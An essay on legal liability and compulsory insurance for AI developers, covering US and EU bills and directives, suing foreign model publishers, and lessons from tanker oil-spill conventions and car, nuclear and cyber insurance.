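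Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months and across all of a developer's models. The family of one person who died after talking to a chatbot could therefore sue under the Act only by proving at least 99 other deaths. The retired woman almost certainly could not sue. Even if a model had contributed to $1 billion of fraud in a year, a court might not count the money victims handed over as property damage.

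Developers would no longer be able to avoid liability by showing that they had been careful, or that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. They also could not rely on contracts that limit their liability, force victims into arbitration or make a customer pay the damages instead. They could still argue that their model did not cause the harm, that their contribution was too remote, or that the victim sued more than six years after discovering the injury.

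The draft has no clause that expressly covers crimes by third parties. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment of the model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release. "Any deployment" presumably includes a terrorist's, and the institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the danger. But a developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular crime, so the old dispute about intervening crimes would continue as a dispute about foreseeability. The drafters could prevent this by adding a sentence.

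Under this bill, if a hobbyist removed the safeguards from a published model, the original developer would remain liable and the hobbyist would not. Only frontier developers are in what the bill calls the chain of development. Victims could recover their full damages from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the rest. The bill exempts hosts, universities, users and businesses that deploy models, unless a frontier developer controls them. Those exempted could still face ordinary negligence claims. The exemptions protect start-ups from the new liability, but leave the parties closest to the misuse with no new reason to prevent it.

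The bill's general rule makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm, without the five-year limit or the mention of foreseeability in the clause on published weights. If that clause replaces the general rule, developers who publish their weights would have less liability than those who keep their models closed, even though only closed models can be withdrawn. If the clause applies alongside the general rule, its purpose is unclear. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

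The Act would not help victims identify the model, though investigators would put far more effort into an attack that killed 100 people than into an $80,000 fraud. The Act also doesn't require developers to have insurance or enough assets to pay damages.

### SB 1047 and other bills

California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm" (quoted in Choi, 2024, *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*). The word "enabling" would have covered misuse more plainly than anything in the ARCH Act, and the reference to derivatives would have covered modified copies. But a developer that took reasonable care would have owed nothing. Choi thinks courts can already hear negligence claims against developers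 without such a statute.

Several other bills would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim against both developers and deployers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would override state laws only where they conflict with it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that a Rhode Island bill, S0358, would apply something close to strict liability when a model injures someone who was not using it. Covering non-users matters for misuse because most victims of fraud and hacking never use the model.

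In the autumn of 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. California and New York have enacted laws that require leading developers to disclose their precautions against certain kinds of severe misuse. Those laws don't make publishers pay for misuse, but the disclosures could help a jury decide what a reasonable developer does.

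### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies in September 2026 that the government could not absolve them of responsibility. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. That demand is itself a rule about how companies must act, although the task force did not specify a penalty.

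Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on cybersecurity and defective products may be too weak for this purpose. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm without being told to, or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Lior is more optimistic about proof, arguing that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. That inference works for a malfunction, but not for a face generator that produces a convincing face, because the generator is working as its developer intended.

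The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he argues that liability achieves little without rules suited to AI. Ramakrishnan gives a more specific reason for having both. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that victims can use against it, and a court may add punitive damages if the developer knew of a serious risk, so liability alone gives developers a reason not to investigate. Mandatory testing by the government or independent experts would remove much of that choice.

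Most AI cases now before American courts concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who killed himself sued the company whose chatbot he had talked to for months. A federal judge in Florida held in May 2025 that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of the family's claim and let the case continue. Seven more lawsuits in California that year blamed OpenAI for users' suicides, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes another case, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, which concerns deepfake images.

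None of these cases tests a publisher's liability for open weights. The defendants ran the services themselves, so the victims knew whom to sue and the companies could have kept records of what happened. A plaintiff could use the *Garcia* ruling to argue that published weights are also a product, but would still have to show that the publisher distributed them commercially.

The White House may also want to rule out claims against developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, which are the claims that matter most for open weights. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress stop states from imposing this liability. WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the recommendation is not binding. The recommendation is consistent with Bessent's position if he means that companies should pay when their own models go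 wrong but not when criminals misuse them.

Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, explains that this distinction is hard to draw because both the developer's design and the user's requests shape what a model produces. A state could require a chatbot company to have a plan for users in crisis, and penalise it for having none regardless of what the users did. But if the state required developers to keep adapting their safeguards to new kinds of misuse, a developer could object that it was being punished for its users' conduct. Alston & Bird, another law firm, finds it unclear how far the recommendation would displace state law. A broad version could prevent a state from applying the ARCH Act to a publisher whose model a terrorist had used, but still allow the state to apply it when a model caused a disaster by itself.

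## How can liability reach an AI provider in another country?

Suppose the company whose AI produced the false face in the retired woman's case is in Shenzhen, China. Even if American law makes the company liable, she still needs a court with power over it, a way to deliver the lawsuit and obtain evidence, and property that a court can seize. The company may have American customers and income if it sells face-swapping by subscription, but it may have neither if it only publishes its model's weights.

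### Finding a court with jurisdiction

A British company's metal-cutting machine badly injured a worker in New Jersey. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there, because it had sold through an independent distributor and had not specifically sought business in that state. Online companies have had less success with this defence. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian company in California over software that had tracked him while he shopped online.

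American courts can therefore reach the subscription service if the fraudster used it from inside the United States. If he subscribed from Myanmar, the company can argue that its American customers are unconnected to the retired woman's loss. The company would have a stronger defence if it had only published the model's weights, because it would have made them available worldwide and a stranger would have used them against an American.

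### Delivering the lawsuit and getting evidence

China belongs to a 1965 treaty on delivering court papers abroad but refuses delivery by post, so the retired woman would have to send the papers through a Chinese government office, which can take many months. She could avoid that delay if the company had an agent in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a victim could sue Volkswagen by serving its American subsidiary, without using the treaty.

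She would then want the service's customer records. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. An American court can penalise a company that refuses, or assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, but neither matters much to a company with nothing to lose in the United States. A publisher of model weights has no such records, so at most she could ask what tests it ran before release.

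### Collecting the money

If the company ignores the lawsuit, the court can rule against it by default. She can then collect from any assets the company has in the United States, including money that American customers or app stores owe it. The subscription service probably has some assets there. A publisher that gives its model away may have none, and then she would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but no treaty requires them to.

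A 2019 Hague convention requires its members, which include the EU and the UK, to enforce many of one another's judgments. China has not joined, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention would probably not help her even if both countries were members. Its provision on injuries covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and her loss was financial. The provision also requires the harmful act to have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment, and the company uploaded its model in Shenzhen.

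### Europe's substitute defendants

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets victims sue somebody closer to them. It makes manufacturers, including providers of AI systems, strictly liable for harm from defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but "mere source code" and the content of digital files do not. A publisher of model weights might argue that they are only a file of numbers, though a court could answer that they determine how the software behaves.

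Suppose that a Chinese company's health app tells a patient in Lyon to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and she is injured. The Chinese company is liable, but she may not be able to collect from it. The directive therefore adds other defendants:

- The importer is liable, and so is any authorised representative, a person in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to act for it.
- If neither exists, she can turn to a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product.
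- If she cannot identify any of these in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself.
- An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace or a trader under its control was supplying the product.

These rules work better for physical goods than for software. Software doesn't need to be stored or packed, and a company that sells it from its own website needs no importer or distributor, so the patient may find nobody in the EU to sue. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. But it exempts most open-source models, except those powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

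Under the directive, if an AI system's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely, and that it was a likely cause of her injury. The company can't cap its liability or exclude it by contract. However, the directive doesn't require anyone to carry insurance, so a small importer may be as judgment-proof as the manufacturer.

The retired woman would get nothing under these rules if she lived in France, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must likewise pay for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A teenager whose classmate made sexual images of her might recover compensation for psychological harm if a doctor certified it. She would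 still have to show that the image generator was defective, which is difficult when it did what its user asked.

### Free software and commercial activity

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to an open repository doesn't by itself bring it within the rules. If a company later builds that model into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer, which would include many businesses that sell fine-tuned models.

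Under the directive, a business can be supplying a product commercially even if it charges nothing for it. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and also sells cloud computing on which customers can run them, so a court might well treat the publication as commercial. The licence also matters, because the directive describes free and open-source software as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Meta's Llama licence may not meet that description, because it requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

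A commercial publisher can still escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, for instance because somebody else removed the safeguards. This defence is less useful to companies that keep control of their software through updates. Giving up control can therefore reduce a developer's legal risk, as with the American sanctions on unchangeable crypto code.

### A late start in many countries

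The directive takes effect only through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Sweden planned for its law to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

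These delays matter because a victim generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until her country has turned it into law. Until then she has only the older national rules, though she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Denmark's draft keeps a separate rule that makes distributors pay unless they can show they were not at fault, according to the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). That would give Danish victims a local defendant even when the distributor has named the manufacturer.

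In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that somebody's carelessness with AI had caused harm. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive such rules.

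### The AI LEAD Act's local agent

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would do more for the retired woman, because its definition of harm includes financial injury. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective AI system that was unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Publishers of open models know that people strip out safeguards, so this defence might not protect them.

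A US Senate bill would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent to receive lawsuits before offering an AI system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* adds that the agent must be a permanent US resident and that the developer must register the agent with the Attorney General. This would spare the retired woman the months of waiting for a Chinese government office. But the agent would only accept legal papers, whereas an authorised representative in the EU can be liable for the harm. The bill also would not require the developer to keep any money in the United States.

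Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, a court may instead hold the deployer liable, meaning the person or business operating the system. An American company that runs a Chinese open model for its customers could then be liable for the model's defects, which gives it reason to test the model first or buy from a developer that will share the cost. But if a fraudster runs the model on his own laptop, he is the deployer, so the rule adds no one else to hold liable.

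In mid-2026, BillTrack50 still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as its last action. A wider AI bill published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes sections on the same subjects, including registration of foreign developers. Josh Hawley, one of the first bill's original sponsors, has since introduced a narrower bill with Chris Murphy on liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

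### How tankers came to carry certificates

Shipping has long dealt with defendants in other countries. Many oil tankers fly the flag of a country that regulates them lightly and has little other connection with their owners. In March 1967 one of them, the Liberian-flagged *Torrey Canyon*, ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. Its owner, a company registered in Bermuda, had few assets besides two sister ships. Four months later one of the sister ships, the *Lake Palourde*, stopped at Singapore for supplies, and a lawyer for the British government went aboard and fixed a writ to its mast. The owner eventually paid Britain and France £3 million.

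Governments did not want to depend on catching a sister ship, so in 1969 they agreed a convention on civil liability for oil pollution, followed by a stronger version in 1992. The shipowner is strictly liable, and victims sue in the country where the pollution occurred. Other member countries must enforce the judgment. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Members must require any such tanker using their ports to carry a certificate of this cover, even if its flag state never joined the convention.

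In return, owners got a cap on what they pay. The cap for the largest tankers is about 90 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly $120 million. An owner loses the cap if it caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Compensation funds pay for some of the damage above the cap.

Collecting more than the cap from an insurer can be very hard. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spanish courts held its London insurer liable for up to $1 billion. English judges refused to enforce the judgment because arbitrators in London had already ruled on the dispute.

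| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | 1992 tanker convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a victim can sue if the maker or owner is out of reach | An importer, representative or, in some cases, distributor | The deployer | The insurer |
| Proof of ability to pay before entering the market | None | None | Insurance certificate |
| Cap on liability | None | None | Yes, in most cases |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Covered | Partly covered, as with fishermen's lost income |

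Under the convention, an owner does not pay if a third party caused all the damage on purpose. If lawmakers copied that exception into an AI law, developers would owe nothing for many deliberate misuses of their models.

### Fewer spills, for several reasons

Tanker spills have become much rarer. ITOPF, an organisation funded by shipowners that helps clean up spills, counted about 79 a year of more than seven tonnes in the 1970s and about six a year in the 2010s. Spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year to fewer than two. Tankers carried more oil at the end of this period than at the start.

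Insurance probably helped reduce spills, since an insurer that expects to pay for them has a reason to inspect ships. But governments also required double hulls, which can keep the oil in when a ship hits something, and port officials began to inspect foreign ships more systematically. Satellite navigation helped crews avoid running aground. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because they came in over the same decades. Spills also fell in the United States, which stayed outside the 1992 convention, but it has its own requirement for proof of insurance, so its record doesn't show what would have happened without such a requirement.

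### Tankers that avoid the system

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries barred their companies from insuring or carrying Russian oil sold above a set price. Traders assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners, as Iran and Venezuela had already done. Estimates of the fleet's size in 2025 ranged from about 600 ships to more than 1,000, depending on which ships analysts counted. By the end of that year the EU had blacklisted nearly 600 ships.

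Many of these tankers have insurance certificates, but it is doubtful whether anyone would pay a claim. Norwegian authorities found that Ro Marine, a company without a licence to sell insurance, had issued documents to ships in the shadow fleet. Other tankers have genuine policies from Russian insurers. In January 2025 the United States put sanctions on two of the largest, which could make it hard for them to pay for a clean-up in Europe.

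In May 2023 the *Pablo*, an old tanker that had carried Iranian oil, exploded off Malaysia, leaving three crew members missing. It was carrying little oil when it exploded. It had no known insurer, its owner did not come forward, and the wreck stayed there for months. In December 2024 two old Russian tankers broke up near the Kerch Strait and spilled thousands of tonnes of fuel oil. They were river tankers sailing under the Russian flag, so the accident is better evidence of the danger of old ships than of the danger of hidden ownership.

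Coastal states have started asking passing ships about their insurance. In December 2024, Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Poland, Finland and Estonia agreed to request proof of insurance from tankers suspected of belonging to the shadow fleet. Germany began questioning tankers passing the island of Fehmarn in July 2025, and Sweden extended its checks to ships that were only passing through. EU rules that took effect the same month require ships passing through to report their insurance.

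A ship that calls at a port has to follow the port's rules, but foreign ships generally have a right to sail past a country's coast. A coastal state can therefore ask a passing tanker for its certificate more easily than it can stop a tanker that has none. It can add a ship that refuses to a sanctions list, but many such ships are already on one.

Navies have more power over a ship that flies a false flag, because it can be treated as stateless and navies may board stateless ships. In January 2026 fourteen European countries warned that they could treat ships using false flags this way. That month the French navy boarded the tanker *Grinch* in the Mediterranean, suspecting it of flying a false flag, and France held it until the owner paid several million euros.

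The shadow fleet still needs ports, but it uses ones in other countries. Russia loads the tankers, and buyers such as India and China accept their cargoes. Insurance certificates therefore work best when every large market requires cover from an insurer that can pay claims.

### What could serve as a port for AI?

An AI company that sells to Americans needs a way for them to pay. In 2006 Congress required payment companies to block transfers to unlawful gambling websites, many of them abroad. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, stopped serving Americans almost immediately. Others stayed, and prosecutors later accused them of disguising payments as purchases of things like golf balls and jewellery. One of them, PokerStars, agreed in 2012 to pay $731 million to settle the case. Payment companies could similarly require proof of insurance from foreign AI services. Some services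 would ask for cryptocurrency instead, but regulated crypto exchanges could block some of those payments if the service was uninsured.

App stores may offer another way to reach a foreign provider. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads of its app in February. The app returned in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. Companies will sometimes accept local rules to gain access to a market. However, people in both countries could still download DeepSeek's published weights throughout this period.

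Cloud companies and business customers can also check whether their suppliers have liability cover. A law could forbid a cloud company to offer a foreign model unless it or the developer had cover for that model. Large customers might ask for a certificate of cover even if no law required it, as they already do with building contractors. Airbnb, for example, could ask for one from the American providers that run the Chinese models it uses. These checks would protect the customers of established businesses fairly well, but scammers who buy from middlemen would avoid them.

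A free download needs no payment, app store or cloud company. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, are the closest equivalent to a port. A government could require these sites to check for a certificate before offering a powerful model, but the publisher could use a site in another country. The weights also have to enter a country only once, whereas a tanker has to return to port with every cargo.

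Some developers that publish model weights, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, also charge for access to models on their own computers. A government could let such a company sell its paid service in the country only if the company had insurance that also covered harm from its published weights. This would give the company a reason to insure weights that earn it nothing directly. But if the insurance cost more than the company earned in that country, it would probably stop selling there and continue publishing weights.

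## Does compulsory insurance prevent harm or only pay for it?

If a law makes AI companies buy insurance before they sell in a country, their victims have someone who can pay. The insurer also has a reason to make its customers more careful, because it loses money when they cause harm. But a company that no longer pays for its own accidents has less reason to be careful. The balance between these effects seems to depend on the industry, and it is quite different for cars, nuclear power and computer security.

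Insurers can charge careful customers less, inspect their premises, make particular precautions a condition of cover, and refuse the worst risks. Some also pay for research. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and that they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers can gain from reducing risks even though those risks bring them customers, because once they have sold a policy at a fixed price, they keep whatever they save on claims. Lower claims also let them undercut their rivals.

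### What the insurer can check

Without insurance, the electric utility with $200 million in assets skips the $3 million precaution that would halve its 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident. Suppose the law requires it to insure for the full $1 billion, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay in claims. An insurer that can check whether the utility has taken the precaution will charge $10 million a year if it has and $20 million if it hasn't, so the utility will take the precaution. An insurer that can't check will charge $20 million either way, so the utility will save nothing by taking it.

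| Insurance | Yearly saving from the $3m precaution for the $200m utility | Yearly saving for a company with over $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2m, so it skips the precaution | $10m, so it takes the precaution |
| Full cover, and the insurer can check | $10m, so it takes the precaution | $10m, so it takes the precaution |
| Full cover, but the insurer can't check | Nothing, so it skips the precaution | Nothing, so it skips the precaution |
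| The insurer can't check, but the company pays the first $400m | $2m, so it skips the precaution | $4m, so it takes the precaution |

The richer company takes the precaution when uninsured but stops once it has an insurer that can't check, which is an example of moral hazard. Insurers often respond with a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer has to pay. A $400 million deductible is enough to make the richer company take the precaution again, but not the utility, which doesn't have $400 million to lose.

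A premium that ignores precautions can still discourage dangerous activities. Without insurance, the utility would run a plant that brought in only $5 million a year, but it would close that plant if insurance cost $20 million. It would also close a plant that brought in $15 million, even though that plant would be worth running with the precaution in place.

### When Trout expects insurance to help

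Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, though he did this research before joining it. He argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only if companies would otherwise take too little care. They might do so because they couldn't pay for a serious accident, are racing rivals to market, or expect the government to rescue them. Because companies already lose sales when their products injure customers, Trout sees more room for insurance to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt bystanders.

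The size of that improvement depends partly on who buys the insurance. Sending an engineer to a factory costs much the same whether the policy is large or small, so insurers inspect large companies but only ask households to fill in forms. People in the industry told Trout that policies worth more than about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

A liability insurer can reduce its claims by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame, for example by keeping damaging facts out of the record. Trout thinks strict liability makes the second approach less attractive because it leaves less to argue about in court. His example in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is workplace accidents. American states made employers pay for these in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.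 The decline can't all be attributed to insurers, because the Depression, the war and new machinery also changed factory work in those years.

For some risks, insurers have little chance to influence behavior. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s sued decades later, when a higher premium could no longer change what their employers had done. Criminals may also prefer insured victims, since a kidnapper who knows that a company has ransom insurance can expect a larger payment.

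Insurers have to work harder when they cover rare disasters, because they can't wait for a few claims and then adjust their prices. Trout finds some support for this in studies of pollution insurance. Insurance sometimes made firms less careful about small, frequent pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

Trout expects the best results from specialist insurers and from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. A mutual's customers benefit directly when claims fall, and they can pressure one another. He expects the worst results from flat-rate compensation funds, such as the American oil spill fund, which collects the same tax on every barrel however careful the company is.

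Competition can also discourage insurers from preventing harm. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower price. A single insurer for the whole industry avoids this problem. But where liability depends on negligence, that insurer might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do.

The framework has so many factors that it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards. It is more convincing where researchers have measured the harm, as they have with cars.

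### Cars

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and 45 states had done so by 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used the different dates of these laws to study traffic deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Many states adopted no-fault rules at the same time, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and people have less right to sue. To separate the two reforms, Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of compulsory insurance only in states and years without no-fault rules.

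Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Their direct effect on traffic deaths was unclear, with some estimates showing an increase and others a decrease. Cohen and Dehejia had expected that people who bought insurance because of the law might drive less carefully, while those who stayed uninsured might drive more carefully because they were now breaking the law.

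Cohen and Dehejia then used the laws to estimate how insurance changed the driving of people who bought it only because they had to. They found that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths, which would mean that a typical law raised deaths by roughly 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the laws' unclear direct effect on deaths, because the method essentially divides a law's effect on deaths by its effect on insurance. More careful driving by lawbreakers doesn't explain the gap, since it would lower both estimates. The gap may come from the years covered, as the figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. The estimate was also no longer statistically significant when they looked only at a four-year window around each law, so it is limited evidence of moral hazard.

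Cohen and Dehejia also found that no-fault rules, which reduce what a driver owes after an accident, raised deaths by about 6%. But according to Trout, a 2010 review by the research organisation RAND looked at the many studies of no-fault rules and found no conclusive evidence that accidents had increased.

*On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that death rates were higher after states raised the minimum cover drivers must have. It suggests that the higher minimum gave some drivers more insurance than they needed and made them less careful. But states don't raise the minimum at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

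Drivers do become more careful when insurers can watch them. In another study that Trout cites, American drivers could let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Those who agreed were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still.

Comparisons between states also miss the safety benefits of insurers' crash tests and lobbying, because a car with an airbag is as safe in a state without compulsory insurance as in one with it. These benefits came from insurers covering most of the country's cars, which they would probably have done without a mandate.

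Car insurance therefore gives little reason to think that a mandate alone makes people more careful. This fits Trout's framework fairly well, because car insurers sell millions of small policies to people who already have a strong reason not to crash.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is almost the opposite case, because insurers have a few large customers and an accident could cost billions. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee compensation after an accident and to persuade private companies to build reactors. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. In return, the Act caps what the industry pays. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current amounts.

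| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

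Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same $100 million as everyone else, or 1% of the harm, although it also loses its plant. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims might wait about four years for all their money.

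The second layer gives each owner a reason to worry about the safety of the other 94 reactors, but little extra reason to look after its own. An AI company would similarly take more interest in its rivals' safety if it had to share the cost of their accidents.

No accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 families and individuals for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

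A severe nuclear accident could easily exceed the cap on American reactor owners' liability. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, whereas the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for insurance against the worst disasters. Supporters answer that victims would get less money, and later, if they had to sue an ordinary company that was going bankrupt.

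### Who made reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer of nuclear liability insurance. Its engineers inspect reactors and recommend changes, and it adjusts each premium according to what they find. But the average premium for a site with one reactor was only about $1.1 million in 2025. A discount on that can't matter much to a company that runs a nuclear plant, so the inspections and advice probably do more for safety than the pricing.

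American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's inspections of nuclear plants as a supplement to those of two other bodies. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator that licenses reactors, which had about 4,000 employees and a $1 billion budget in 2012. The other is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island because owners feared that another accident at any plant would shut down all of them.

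Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, call INPO a major factor in the nuclear industry's improved safety. American reactors produced on average less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, which suggests that their owners had become much better at running them. The United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

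Insurance gives INPO some of its power. The regulator requires every site to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up its own plant, and only one insurer sells it, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join INPO, as Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. An owner that left INPO would lose insurance it needs to keep operating. At least once, INPO has used its influence to remove a company's chief executive and chief operating officer. Managers had ignored its warnings, so INPO shared them with the company's board and the regulator.

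In his 2026 article, Trout says that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than 90%, and he gives insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to isolate because every commercial reactor has both insurance and a regulator, which leaves no uninsured reactors for comparison. Insurers had also covered reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, so the creation of INPO and the regulator's response to the accident seem better explanations for what changed afterwards.

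Insurers seem to have judged the danger of nuclear power better than the government did. In the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while the latest government report at the time put it at one in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right. They had very little data, but they stood to lose money if they were wrong.

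### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against hacking. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, and then give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, much faster than the government could write regulations.

The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that it did little to make computers more secure. They point out that companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Hackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, led insurers to double or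 triple many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid the same as before. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a rival.

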